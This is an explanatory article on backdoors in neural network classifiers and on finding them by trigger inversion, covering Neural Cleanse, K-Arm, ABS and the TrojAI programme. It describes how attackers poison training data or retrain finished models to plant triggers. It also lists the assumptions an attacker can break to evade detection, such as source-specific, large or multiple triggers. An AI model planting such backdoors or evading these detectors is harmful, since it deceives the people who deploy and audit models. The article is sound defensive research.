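# Finding and Removing Neural Network Backdoors by Searching for a Shortcut, and Where the Search Fails

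## What a backdoor is and why it may leave a shortcut

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model then gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance, but otherwise it works as its user expects. Research on backdoors began with image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The standard backdoor in a classifier makes it output one class, the target label, whenever the picture contains the trigger. A source class is a class whose pictures the trigger redirects to the target label. Some researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

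Backdoors are a danger because many people use models that somebody else trained. Training a large network is expensive, so firms have a cloud provider do it, or download a finished model and adapt it. Either way they receive a file of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights what the model will do on every input. Testing cannot rule out a backdoor either. There are about 10^7398 possible colour pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, far too many to test, and an ordinary test set will not contain a trigger that only the attacker knows.

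In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. A trigger that redirects any picture is a small change with a large and uniform effect, so a defender can search directly for a change like that. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a multi-year programme at the US intelligence community's research agency. It describes this kind of search as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as the models grew.

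### How a backdoor gets into a model

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the first demonstration of a backdoor. They imagined a user who sends a network's design to an outside trainer, gets trained weights back, and accepts the model if it scores well on pictures the user kept aside. A dishonest trainer can add pictures to the training set that carry the trigger and a false label. The network learns the false association alongside its proper task, so it can still pass the user's check.

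Gu and colleagues first tested backdoors on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 combinations of a source digit and a different target digit. The error on clean pictures was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor, and sometimes it was lower. On pictures with the trigger, the model failed to give the attacker's chosen answer at most 0.09% of the time. They then tested photographs of American traffic signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored models classified more than 90% of the stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. When the researchers put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

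A backdoor can partly survive retraining, so someone who adapts a backdoored model in good faith may inherit part of the backdoor's effect. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The new model was 74.9% accurate on clean pictures and 61.6% accurate on pictures with the trigger.

An attacker can also add a backdoor after training. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) took finished models, without their original training data, and retrained part of each network around a trigger fitted to that network. This method, usually known as Trojan Attack, took minutes to hours, whereas the original training takes weeks to months. In a face-recognition model, a small semi-transparent stamp made the network identify photographs of other people as the actor A.J. Buckley, including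 people absent from its training set. Across five applications, the altered models made on average 2.35% additional errors in testing. A model from a trusted trainer can therefore still contain a backdoor, since anyone who handled the file afterwards could have changed it.

In 2017, Gu and colleagues used a broader definition of a backdoor than the one the shortcut defence relies on. Their trigger could be any property of the input that the attacker picks, and the wrong answer could differ from one input to the next. In some of their digit models, the backdoor made the model classify each digit as the next one, so there was no single target label. Wang and colleagues narrowed the definition to a trigger that sends arbitrary inputs from any class to the same label, and their argument for a shortcut depends on this restriction.

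### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a classifier fail. It resembles an input with a trigger, but it exploits an error left by ordinary training, without any change to the model, whereas a backdoor is a weakness that somebody put there. Gu and colleagues call adversarial examples "bugs in non-malicious models". Wang and colleagues add that an adversarial change fits one picture and has no effect on others, while the same trigger works on all of them.

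That last contrast is weaker than it sounds. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) had already shown that a single, nearly invisible change can alter the output of networks without backdoors on most pictures. The paper tested six well-known classifiers on a standard set of 50,000 photographs and allowed no pixel value to move by more than 10, where the largest value in a typical picture is about 250. One fixed change altered the output for between 77.8% and 93.7% of the photographs, depending on the network. These changes come close to doing what a trigger does, but they only had to produce some wrong label, not a chosen one.

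Reese and colleagues explain that when a patch on a picture causes strong misclassification, the cause could be a backdoor or an adversarial weakness. If the model is badly trained and keeps confusing one class with another, the cause is even harder to identify. Such false alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, so the evaluators made their test models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. This widened the gap between backdoored and clean models in the contests, but a defender in the field has to work with whatever model the supplier sends. These cases are hard to distinguish because whether a model has a backdoor depends partly on its history, and tests on a finished model measure only its behaviour.

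### What the defender has, and wants

Wang and colleagues assume the defender has the trained model, a set of correctly labelled clean inputs, and enough computing power to run and modify the model. In the hard case, the defender does not have the original training data, so cannot check it for suspicious labels or use it to train a replacement. TrojAI focused on this case because organisations that buy or download models rarely see how the supplier trained them.

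The defender wants to use these materials to determine whether the model has a backdoor and, if so, what its target label is. The defender also wants to repair the model so that it ignores the trigger and keeps its clean accuracy (its accuracy on inputs without a trigger). Recovering the trigger is another goal, mostly because the repair depends on it.

Discarding the model would be simpler, but Wang and colleagues note that a replacement can be hard to get, for instance when the user depends on one supplier's model or has an unusual task. Repairing every model without testing it first also has drawbacks. Reese and colleagues point out that repair always reduces clean accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model had no backdoor, and that it can't be guaranteed to remove all the hidden behaviour. Testing first isn't fully reliable either, because a detector can always miss a backdoor.

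Wang and colleagues considered more direct ways to detect a backdoor before they settled on a search. Scanning incoming pictures for the trigger is hard because it can have any shape. Looking for strange activity inside the network is also hard because researchers did not understand its internal layers well enough. Another proposal was to check whether the model's mistakes on ordinary inputs lean towards one label, but this consistently failed to detect the backdoor in one of their own models, a traffic sign classifier.

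### The argument for a shortcut

A classifier divides the space of all possible pictures into regions, one for each class. To change the model's answer, one has to change the picture until it crosses a boundary. In a model without a backdoor, a single change that moves pictures of every other class into the region of some label t should be large, because the pictures start from all over the space and the change has to overpower whatever features each of them contains. Wang and colleagues picture a backdoor trigger as adding an extra dimension to this space. A picture that contains the trigger has a high value along that dimension and falls into the region of t, whatever else is in it. This creates a shortcut, a single small change that moves many inputs from their own classes to one target label.

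The argument can be made exact. Write f(x) for the class that the model assigns to picture x, x ⊕ T for the picture after a change T, and |T| for the size of the change, which Wang and colleagues count in pixels replaced. For any label t, define δ(any→t) as the size of the smallest change that sends every clean picture from the other classes to t:

δ(any→t) = min { |T′| : f(x ⊕ T′) = t for every clean x whose class is not t }

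Suppose the model has a backdoor with trigger T and target label t, and that T is a universal trigger, one that works on inputs from every source class. Then T meets the condition inside the braces. The smallest member of a set cannot be larger than any other member, so

δ(any→t) ≤ |T|

That step follows from the definition of a universal trigger and requires no assumptions about neural networks. If the trigger is a white 4-by-4-pixel square on a 32-by-32-pixel traffic-sign picture, then δ(any→t) is at most 16 pixels, or 1.6% of the picture, however the attacker trained the network.

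Real triggers do not quite work on every input. In the models that Wang and colleagues studied, the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label, ranged from 97.0% to 99.9%. A defender therefore has to replace "every" with some fraction, and if that fraction is higher than the trigger's success rate, T is no longer in the set and the bound no longer follows. T must also be the kind of change that the defender is considering. The smallest change need not be T. It may be a fragment of the attacker's trigger, or something that looks different and happens to work. This hardly matters for deciding whether the model has a backdoor, but it may matter a great deal for removing one.

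On its own the bound does not detect anything, since the defender does not know |T| and has nothing to compare δ(any→t) with. Wang and colleagues supply the comparison with a second inequality. Call a label clean if no backdoor targets it. Then, they propose,

|T| ≪ δ(any→i) for every clean label i

where ≪ means "is far smaller than". Put the two together and the target label should lie much closer to everything than any clean label does. The defender estimates δ for each label in turn by numerical optimisation and then checks whether one value is abnormally low.

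Detection depends entirely on the second inequality, which does not follow from any definition. It rests on the empirical assumptions that the attacker will keep the trigger small to hide it and that ordinary training leaves no comparably small change that would move every input into a clean class. Wang and colleagues present the inequality as intuition and then test it by experiment, but experiments on some models cannot establish it for all.

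There was already reason to be careful about the claim that clean labels are far away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their universal changes sent most pictures to a few "dominant labels", even though the changes were not designed to target them. They guessed that these classes occupy large regions of the image space. Such a class could be unusually close to all the others in a model with no backdoor. *DeBackdoor* (2025) reports cases closer to the defender's problem. In some clean models, a search for small patches repeatedly led to the same class because pictures of other classes needed little alteration to resemble it.

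The evidence from universal perturbations does not refute the bet, because it uses a different measure of size. These perturbations change the whole picture very slightly, so they are about as large as a change can be when size is the number of altered pixels. A small white square is tiny by that measure, but it is the larger change when size is the largest change to any one pixel, at least if the square covers something dark. The bet therefore includes a choice of measure, since the inequality can hold under one and fail under another.

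A universal trigger implies a short path to its target label, but inferring a trigger from a short path requires assuming that clean models lack short paths.

### Six assumptions

The defender can use this argument to decide whether a model has a backdoor, and then to repair it, only if six assumptions hold. The attacker controls whether several of them hold, and an attacker who knows the defence can choose to make them false.

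1. The trigger works from every source class. This is false of a source-specific trigger, which works only on inputs from certain classes: T then no longer moves every input, and the bound on δ(any→t) disappears.

2. The trigger is small in the space that the defender searches. A colour filter over a whole photograph may look innocent to a person, yet it alters every pixel.

3. Most labels are clean. If the attacker plants backdoors for many labels in the same model, short paths become normal there and none of them stands out.

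4. Gradient descent, the step-by-step numerical search that the defender runs, can find the shortcut. A search that gets stuck on a larger change overstates δ(any→t), perhaps by enough to make the target label look clean.

5. Clean models have no equally short shortcuts. Some classes may be easy to imitate with a slight change, which creates a natural shortcut, one that arises in ordinary training with no attacker, and the defender may then condemn an honest model or suspect the wrong label.

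6. Removing the response to the recovered trigger removes the backdoor. The recovered trigger is whatever change the search found, and if it acts through different neurons from the attacker's own trigger, a repair can disable the first and leave the second working.

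## Searching for the smallest trigger for each label

Nobody can compute δ(any→t) exactly for a real network, because that would mean trying every possible change that might send all pictures to label t. Wang and colleagues estimate it by trigger inversion. For each label, they optimise a change to the input until it sends clean pictures to that label, then use the size of this recovered trigger as the estimate of δ. A traffic-sign model with 43 labels yields 43 recovered triggers, and if an attacker planted one backdoor, 42 of them don't correspond to any planted backdoor.

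### The mask and the pattern

A recovered trigger has two parts. The pattern, Δ, is a complete picture with the same height, width and colour channels as the input. The mask, m, is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel position, and it sets how much of the pattern shows through. Stamping the trigger on a picture x gives a new picture x′:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

The formula applies to each pixel separately, with the same mask value m for the red, green and blue channels. Where m is 0, the original pixel stays, and where m is 1, the pattern replaces it. Where m is 0.3, the new pixel is 70% original and 30% pattern.

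The attacks that Wang and colleagues studied used masks containing only zeros and ones, but the search also allows values in between so that it can use gradient descent. A mask of only zeros and ones for a 32-by-32 picture has 2^1024 possible settings, with no gradual way to move from one to another. With a continuous mask, the defender can calculate how the model's output would change with slightly more of the pattern at each position, adjust all 1,024 values a little, and repeat.

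The size of the trigger, |m|, is the sum of the mask values. If every value is zero or one, this is the number of pixels replaced. A pixel that shows the pattern at half strength counts as half a pixel, so recovered sizes come out as decimals.

The search has to make the trigger work and also keep it small, so it minimises a sum of two terms:

minimise over m and Δ: (average over clean x of −ln p_t(x′)) + λ·|m|

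Here p_t(x′) is the probability that the model assigns to the suspected label t after stamping. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is near zero when that probability is near one and grows as it falls. The second term penalizes the trigger's size, with weight λ. If λ is too low, the recovered trigger works but is needlessly large, and if it is too high, the trigger is small but the model still gives the pictures their original labels. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that the trigger flips more than 99% of the clean pictures to t. They found that detection did not depend much on the exact threshold.

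### A worked example

Take a greyscale picture of four pixels, a, b, c and d, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and suppose that the clean picture is entirely black. The model has a backdoor with target label t, and the trigger is a white pixel at d. Write L_t for the lead of t over the picture's own label, meaning the difference between the two scores that the model computes. The model outputs t when L_t is above zero. Let

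L_t = a + b + c + 8d − 4

Another label, u, has no backdoor, and its lead is

L_u = 2(a + b + c) − 4

Both leads are −4 on the black picture. Extra brightness never lowers either lead, so a pattern that is white everywhere is as good as any. With that pattern, each stamped pixel equals its mask value, since (1 − m)·0 + m·1 = m, so we only need to find the mask. If we ignore all other labels, the cross-entropy for a lead of L is ln(1 + e^(−L)).

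We first search for t, with λ = 0.5. When the mask is empty, brightening d slightly lowers the cross-entropy by 7.9 per unit, and brightening a, b or c lowers it by 0.98 per unit. Both gains exceed the penalty of 0.5 per unit, so the search brightens all four pixels, d fastest. The gains shrink as the lead L_t grows. Once L_t passes zero, the gain from a, b or c is below the penalty, so those pixels fade back to black. The search settles at d = 0.84, where the gain from d equals the penalty. The recovered trigger has size 0.84 and sits on the attacker's pixel.

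For u, the same search has to spread the trigger across a, b and c. It settles at a total of 2.55, about three times the size for t, which is the gap the defender hopes to see.

When λ = 2, the search for t still succeeds, with d = 0.64. But for u, no pixel can gain more than 1.96 per unit of mask, which is less than the penalty, so the search returns an empty mask. Judged by size alone, u would have the shortest path, even though the picture never changed class. Sizes are comparable only between triggers that work about equally well, which is why the defender adjusts λ separately for each label. In the example, the defender can set λ just under 4 for t and just under 1 for u. The sizes then approach 0.5 and 2, the true values of δ.

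Real networks show a similar contrast. In an infected traffic-sign model that Wang and colleagues published with their code, the search recovered a trigger of size 16.1 for label 33, while the median over all labels was 64.5. Their anomaly index measures how far a label's trigger size lies from the median.

### Recovered triggers against the attacker's own

Wang and colleagues had planted or obtained the backdoors themselves, so they could compare each recovered trigger with the original. Four of their models had a BadNets backdoor triggered by a white square in the bottom right corner. The other two were face-recognition models altered by Trojan Attack, one with a square trigger and one with a trigger like a watermark. The last column of the table shows how much the recovered and original triggers rely on the same neurons, from 0 (none in common) to 1 (all).

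| Model | Original size | Recovered size | Recovered as share of original | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.00 | 75% | 0.807 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 16 | 14.71 | 92% | 0.892 |
| Faces of 1,283 people (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.79 | 91% | 0.583 |
| Faces of 65 people (PubFig) | 576 | 171.11 | 30% | 0.775 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% | 0.104 |
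| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% | 0.117 |

All six recovered triggers were smaller than the originals and worked at least as well, with attack success rates above 97.5%, compared with above 97.0% for the attackers' triggers. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the difference in size. A network trained on a white square may not learn its exact shape and colour, so the most effective trigger can differ slightly from the attacker's. The penalty on size also removes pixels the backdoor does not need. In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger still appeared in the same corner and looked roughly like the square, though in the colour models many of its pixels were not white.

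In the two Trojan Attack models, the recovered trigger appeared in a different part of the picture and did not resemble the original. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the attack retraining the network around a few chosen neurons, which inevitably alters others and makes the network respond to a wide range of triggers. The search then returns the smallest one it can find. This explanation fits the trigger sizes, but Wang and colleagues did not test it separately.

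A smaller recovered trigger helps detection because it makes the target label stand out more, but it may badly mislead a defender who wants to know what the attacker's trigger looks like.

### Do the two triggers use the same neurons?

Two changes to a picture could look different but still affect the network in the same way. To check, Wang and colleagues looked at the second-to-last layer, where the network has condensed the picture into its most relevant features. They ranked the neurons there by how much more active they were on triggered pictures than on clean ones. The attack still worked when they set all but the top 1% of these neurons to zero.

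Wang and colleagues then measured the average activation of these top neurons on 1,000 randomly selected clean and triggered pictures. In the traffic-sign model, the average was 42.9 on clean pictures, 270.1 with the recovered trigger and 304.1 with the original. Across all six models, the recovered trigger raised the average to between 3.5 and 7.3 times its clean level. They concluded that both triggers activate the same neurons.

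The evidence for this is much better in the BadNets models, where the recovered trigger produced 74% to 89% of the activation that the original did, than in the Trojan Attack models, where it produced only about half. The measurement also shows only that the recovered trigger activates the neurons that the original works through, and the recovered trigger might work mainly through other neurons.

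An appendix to the paper covers this possibility. For each model, Wang and colleagues took the top 1% of neurons for the original trigger and, separately, the top 1% for the recovered trigger. The overlap in the table is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It was at least 0.58 in the BadNets models, but only 0.104 and 0.117 for Trojan Attack, which means the two equal-sized sets share about a fifth of their neurons. Wang and colleagues understate this difference when they call it a "slightly different set of neurons". It matters most for pruning, the repair that switches off the neurons most responsive to the recovered trigger.

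### The cost of searching every label

On one graphics processor in 2019, the search took 14.6 seconds per label for the YouTube Face model, or 5.2 hours for its 1,283 labels. For the larger Trojan Attack models, with 2,622 labels each, a full search could take 17 days. The number of searches grows much faster if the defender also looks for source-specific triggers, because each pair of source class and target label needs its own search.

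Wang and colleagues noticed that the optimisation finds an approximate trigger within its first few steps and then refines it. So they ran a short search on every label, ranked the labels by trigger size, and stopped once the 100 smallest stayed mostly the same from one step to the next. They then ran the full search on only those 100 labels and 100 random ones, which were included to show the typical trigger size. For YouTube Face, this cut the total time to 1.3 hours, and the target label was still among those flagged.

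The saving depends on the target label ranking near the top early on, and it often does not. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) followed the search in a random sample of backdoored models from the first four rounds of the TrojAI contest. After two rounds of optimisation for each label, the true target had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of the models. In one model with 14 labels, a rule that kept the five best labels after ten steps discarded the target. On average, this kind of early selection classified 58% of the TrojAI models correctly, when guessing would get about half.

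The alternative, K-Arm, never discards a label because of poor early results. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses which slot machine's arm to pull without knowing the machines' payouts. In K-Arm, each arm is a label, or a pair of source class and target label, and each pull is one round of optimisation. A round ends when the search finds a smaller trigger than before that still flips over 99% of the pictures, or when it reaches its step limit.

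After two warm-up rounds for every arm, K-Arm repeatedly picks one arm to continue. In about 70% of rounds it picks the arm with the highest score, and otherwise it picks at random. An arm scores higher the faster its trigger has shrunk for the time spent on it, and the smaller that trigger already is. The rate of shrinking matters more early on, but size mostly determines the score once all the triggers have nearly stopped shrinking. A clean label may lead at the start, but its trigger tends to stop shrinking at a fairly large size, and the target label can then overtake it. By the end, the target had the smallest trigger in about 90% of the sampled models.

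In the first round of TrojAI, where the models had five labels, K-Arm took 276 seconds per model on average, compared with 624 for Neural Cleanse. In the next three rounds, which had more labels and source-specific triggers, K-Arm took between 1,624 and 1,957 seconds, while Neural Cleanse took more than 30,000, so K-Arm cut the time by at least 93%.

K-Arm spends most of its remaining time on the warm-up, which still covers every arm. Shen and colleagues shorten it with a quick test on clean pictures. The attacker trains the network on pictures from many classes that have the trigger and the target label, so the network also partly associates the ordinary features of those classes with the target. The target label therefore tends to score fairly high even on clean pictures. Dropping every label without consistently high scores reduced the average time in those three rounds to between 111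 and 166 seconds and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

This quick test brings back some of the risk of early selection, because it will miss a backdoor whose target label gets low scores on clean pictures. Shen and colleagues tested ten small models with increasing degrees of this property, and detection fell from 100% to 70% and then 40%. The models' accuracy also fell, from 80.0% to 71.4% and then 65.5%, so hiding a backdoor this way would have made an attacker's model visibly worse.

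K-Arm searched less than Neural Cleanse but was more accurate, classifying 90% of the models correctly in the first round, compared with 72%. This is partly because K-Arm doesn't complete the search for unpromising labels. Shen and colleagues explain that when a defender optimises every clean label to the end, some of those searches find small natural shortcuts that look like backdoors.

### Starting from the neurons

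Whether the search gets stuck can depend on its random starting point. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, ran Neural Cleanse on a ten-class classifier with a backdoor that made it label any picture with a yellow rectangle "airplane". From 60% of random starting points, the search recovered something close to the rectangle. From the other 40%, it recovered a shape that is probably a wing. For the clean label "deer", it produced what looked like an antler. A wing is a real feature of airplanes and may be no smaller than an antler, so the same model could pass or fail the test by chance.

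Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) examines individual neurons before it searches for a trigger. It runs the model on a clean picture, then varies the activation of one neuron while holding the others in its layer fixed, and records how each label's score responds. A neuron that belongs to a backdoor should raise one label's score far above the rest on every clean picture, because the trigger has to work on all of them. ABS ranks neurons by how far they raise their strongest label beyond the next strongest. Neurons for ordinary features often raise several labels together, so they rank lower.

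Some ordinary neurons still reach the top of the list, so ABS tests each candidate by searching for an input pattern that raises the neuron's activation to the suspicious level. It reports a backdoor only if stamping that pattern on the clean pictures makes the network assign them the same label. Liu and colleagues expect the search to fail for most ordinary neurons, because each one's activation is tied to that of many others and is hard to raise alone.

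ABS needs far fewer clean pictures than Neural Cleanse. When triggers covered 6% of the picture, Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of the backdoored models using 50,000 training pictures, but only 20% using one picture per class. Liu and colleagues report that ABS, using one picture per class, had detection rates above 90% in most of their tests, which covered 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. But unlike Neural Cleanse, ABS assumes that a single neuron is enough to raise the model's output for the target label, so it may miss a backdoor that depends on several neurons acting together.

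ABS did much worse on the TrojAI models. Shen and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ABS, found that it classified 69% of them correctly on average. ABS examined only the ten top-ranked neurons, and in one first-round model the neuron that carried the backdoor ranked 134th. Choosing ten neurons in advance can miss the right one, much as choosing five labels in advance can. On the contest's hidden test models, ABS's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 over the four rounds, while K-Arm's stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

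### Improving the optimiser

Part of the difficulty comes from the stamping formula, x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. A small change in the mask m changes x′ in proportion to Δ − x, and a small change in the pattern Δ changes x′ in proportion to m. If the pattern starts with an unhelpful colour at some pixel, the penalty drives the mask there towards zero. The colour at that pixel then hardly affects the output, so the search barely corrects it.

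Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, remove the mask and optimise the change to each pixel directly, using one variable for brightening and another for darkening. The penalty passes both variables through an S-shaped curve that is flat at each end, with no change at one end and the largest possible change at the other. This encourages the search to leave most pixels untouched and change a few strongly, while a pixel that has reached one end can still move away from it.

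They compared the two optimisers by searching for natural shortcuts between eight pairs of classes in a normally trained classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The Neural Cleanse triggers altered more than 25,000 of the roughly 50,000 pixels and worked on 42% of new pictures on average. The new optimiser's triggers altered between 432 and 822 pixels, worked on 62%, and took less than half the time to find.

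The size comparison somewhat favours the new method. Tao and colleagues count every altered pixel equally, while Neural Cleanse minimises the sum of the mask values, to which a very faint change adds almost nothing. Many Neural Cleanse masks consist largely of such faint changes. These changes did have some effect in one turtle-to-kangaroo trigger from Neural Cleanse. When Tao and colleagues deleted the faintest ones until 822 pixels were left, the trigger's success rate fell from 28% to 22%, compared with 70% for their own trigger of that size.

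The gain in detecting backdoors was smaller. Replacing K-Arm's optimiser with the new one raised detection accuracy on 300 TrojAI models by two percentage points, from about 90%. One likely reason is that a better optimiser finds smaller triggers for clean labels as well as for the target label, and detection depends on the difference in size between the two.

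## Deciding whether a shortcut is abnormally short

Once the search produces a trigger for every label, the defender has to decide whether the smallest one is suspiciously small. No fixed pixel threshold works for every model, because the typical trigger size depends on the images, the classes and the network.

### The anomaly index

To compare one label with the rest, the defender needs a typical trigger size and a measure of how much the sizes vary. The usual choices are the mean and the standard deviation, but a single very small trigger pulls the mean down and inflates the standard deviation, so they understate how unusual that trigger is. Suppose a model has five labels, with trigger sizes of 60, 62, 64, 66 and 10. The mean is 52.4 and the standard deviation is 21.3, so the last label's trigger is only 2.0 standard deviations below the mean.

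Medians are much less sensitive to one extreme value. The median size here is 62. The five sizes differ from it by 2, 0, 2, 4 and 52, and the median of those differences, called the median absolute deviation, is 2. The anomaly index divides a label's distance from the median by a scaled version of this number:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so multiplying the median absolute deviation by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, gives an estimate of the standard deviation. In the example, the small trigger's index is 52/2.97, or 17.5.

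Wang and colleagues flag a label as a likely target if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. They ignore labels whose triggers are far larger than the median, since those labels are unusually hard to reach.

In the traffic-sign model that Wang and colleagues published, where label 33 had a trigger of size 16.12 against a median of 64.47, the scaled deviation is 13.24. (Their program prints this number as "MAD", but it already includes the factor of 1.4826.) The index of label 33 is therefore

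(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65

It is the only label flagged. The cut-off for this model is 64.47 − 2 × 13.24, or about 38 pixels. The test would have missed the attacker's trigger if the search had recovered it at a larger size, even though 38 pixels is less than 4% of the picture.

### The results in 2019

All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested had an index above 3, and all the clean versions were below 2. In four of the six, the test flagged only the true target label. It also flagged one clean label in the Trojan Square model and 23 in the YouTube Face model. The YouTube Face model was still correctly identified as backdoored, but the defender was left with 24 possible targets. Wang and colleagues thought this was harmless because the extra labels were in fact easier to reach than the rest, and repairing them too lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

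They also wrote that a model with an index above 3 has a more than 99.7% probability of being infected. But 99.7% is the share of a bell curve within three standard deviations of its centre, so it describes how rarely a clean label would be that far out if clean trigger sizes followed that curve. The probability that a particular model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are and on how often clean models produce small triggers for other reasons.

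A model with more labels should have more flagged by chance. If trigger sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% would lie more than two standard deviations below the centre, so a clean model with 43 labels would have about one false flag, and a clean model with 1,283 labels would have about 29. YouTube Face had 23 false flags, which is close to 29, but its clean version had none, so the bell curve seems to predict the smallest triggers in real models poorly. The false alarm rate therefore has to come from tests on clean models, and in 2019 there were only five, because the two Trojan Attack models shared the same clean original.

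### Large triggers

If the attacker's trigger is large, the recovered trigger tends to be large too, which makes the target label hard to distinguish from the clean ones. Wang and colleagues gradually enlarged the white square on the traffic signs from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16. The index fell below 2 once the square was larger than 14 by 14, or 19% of the picture. This limit of 196 pixels is much higher than the cut-off of 38 pixels in the published model, presumably because the search often recovers a trigger much smaller than the original.

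The limit was 18% of the picture for handwritten digits, which have ten classes, and 39% for YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes. When there are more classes to override, a clean label's trigger has to be larger, which raises the cut-off. They expected people to notice triggers above these limits, but acknowledged that some large triggers might be less obvious.

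*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of large triggers that look ordinary, such as a reflection in a window or two particular people appearing in the same picture. A defender could look for these by accepting larger recovered triggers as evidence of a backdoor, but larger triggers are easy to find in clean models too. In the second round of TrojAI, the planted polygon triggers covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let the neuron-based detector ABS search for triggers up to that size, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

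### Many target labels

Each additional target label lowers the median and increases the spread, so both describe the clean labels less accurately. Once more than half the labels have backdoors, the median is the size of a backdoor's trigger.

The test fails well before that point. As a rough estimate, if trigger sizes for clean labels follow a bell curve with the median and spread of the published traffic-sign model, and every target label has a trigger of size 16, a target label's index is about 3.5 with one target label, 2.5 with eight, and 1.7 with 13. In real traffic-sign models, Wang and colleagues found detection very difficult once more than eight of the 43 labels had backdoors. The test still worked with backdoors in up to three of the ten digits, 24 of the 65 people in PubFig, and 375 of the 1,283 people in YouTube Face.

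Too many backdoors can make a model worse at its task or make the triggers less reliable, which should discourage attackers. But the digit, traffic-sign and PubFig models could learn a separate trigger for every label with no effect on accuracy. Only in YouTube Face did the average attack success rate drop noticeably, once more than 15.6% of the labels had triggers. (An attacker can also plant several triggers for the same label, but this is mainly a problem for the repair.)

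The search itself still worked in these traffic-sign models. For every target label, it recovered a trigger that looked like the original and was smaller than the trigger for any clean label. A person examining the recovered triggers might therefore notice the backdoors even when no label stood out statistically.

### Two or three classes

Many classifiers have only two classes, as when a spam filter sorts messages. The anomaly index cannot work for them. Call the two trigger sizes a and b, with a smaller than b. The median of two numbers is halfway between them, so both sizes are (b − a)/2 away from it. The median absolute deviation is then also (b − a)/2, and the index of either label is

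[(b − a)/2] / [1.4826 × (b − a)/2] = 1/1.4826 = 0.67

The sizes cancel out. A two-class model has an index of 0.67 whether its triggers cover 60 and 61 pixels or 1 and 1,000, and it can never reach the threshold of 2. (If the sizes are equal, the index is zero divided by zero.)

With three classes the index can exceed 2, but its value depends heavily on how similar the two larger triggers are. If the sizes are a, b and c in increasing order, the median is b and the median absolute deviation is the smaller of b − a and c − b. The smallest trigger is flagged only if the gap below b is more than about three times the gap above it. Sizes of 10, 60 and 100 give an index of 0.84, so the test misses a trigger one-sixth the size of the next. Sizes of 58, 64 and 65 give an index of 4.0, although all three triggers are nearly the same size. For models with so few classes, the defender needs an outside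 comparison, such as the trigger sizes in similar models known to be clean.

### Natural shortcuts in clean models

Liu and colleagues downloaded an ordinary ImageNet classifier and found a natural shortcut in it, a 25-by-25-pixel patch that made it classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird. Close up, the patch looks like a junco's eyes and beak. Liu and colleagues expect shortcuts like this between any two similar classes, because the model has to tell them apart by small features.

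The second round of TrojAI had many such pairs. One clean model had two classes of blue octagon that differed only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS found a trigger that resembled the symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse flagged the model as backdoored. Across the round, Neural Cleanse flagged 332 of the 552 clean models, whereas in 2019 it had flagged none of the clean models it was tested on.

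To study this problem across teams, Reese and colleagues took each team's best entry in each of the first 12 TrojAI rounds for the program's final report and identified the clean models that at least half of the entries misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine rounds and 1% to 3% in the other three, including the second round, where there were two out of 72. So although natural shortcuts badly misled some detectors in the second round, different teams' best entries rarely failed on the same clean model.

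Reese and colleagues then looked for features that the misjudged models shared. In the fifth round, which used text, half of them were trained on the same dataset, out of 11. In the fourth and fifth rounds, the misjudged models also tended to have stronger adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. This is surprising because the organisers had introduced adversarial training in the third round partly to suppress natural shortcuts, and Liu and colleagues saw a lower false alarm rate in that round. Neither pattern held in every round, and Reese and colleagues do not claim that either caused the errors. A detector can also misjudge a clean model for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

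To test for shortcuts directly, Reese and colleagues optimised patches on the traffic-sign models of the eleventh round. They varied the patch's size, placed it either on the sign or in the background, and used five random starts for each model. A large background patch, covering 3.5% of the picture, worked very well on clean and backdoored models alike, probably because the model treated it as the main sign. Small patches on the sign were the closest match to the planted triggers. Some succeeded more than 80% of the time on backdoored models, but many of those were rediscoveries of the attacker's trigger. After the researchers removed patches that shared a source class or target label with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models gave similar results. No remaining small patch on the sign exceeded 80%, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

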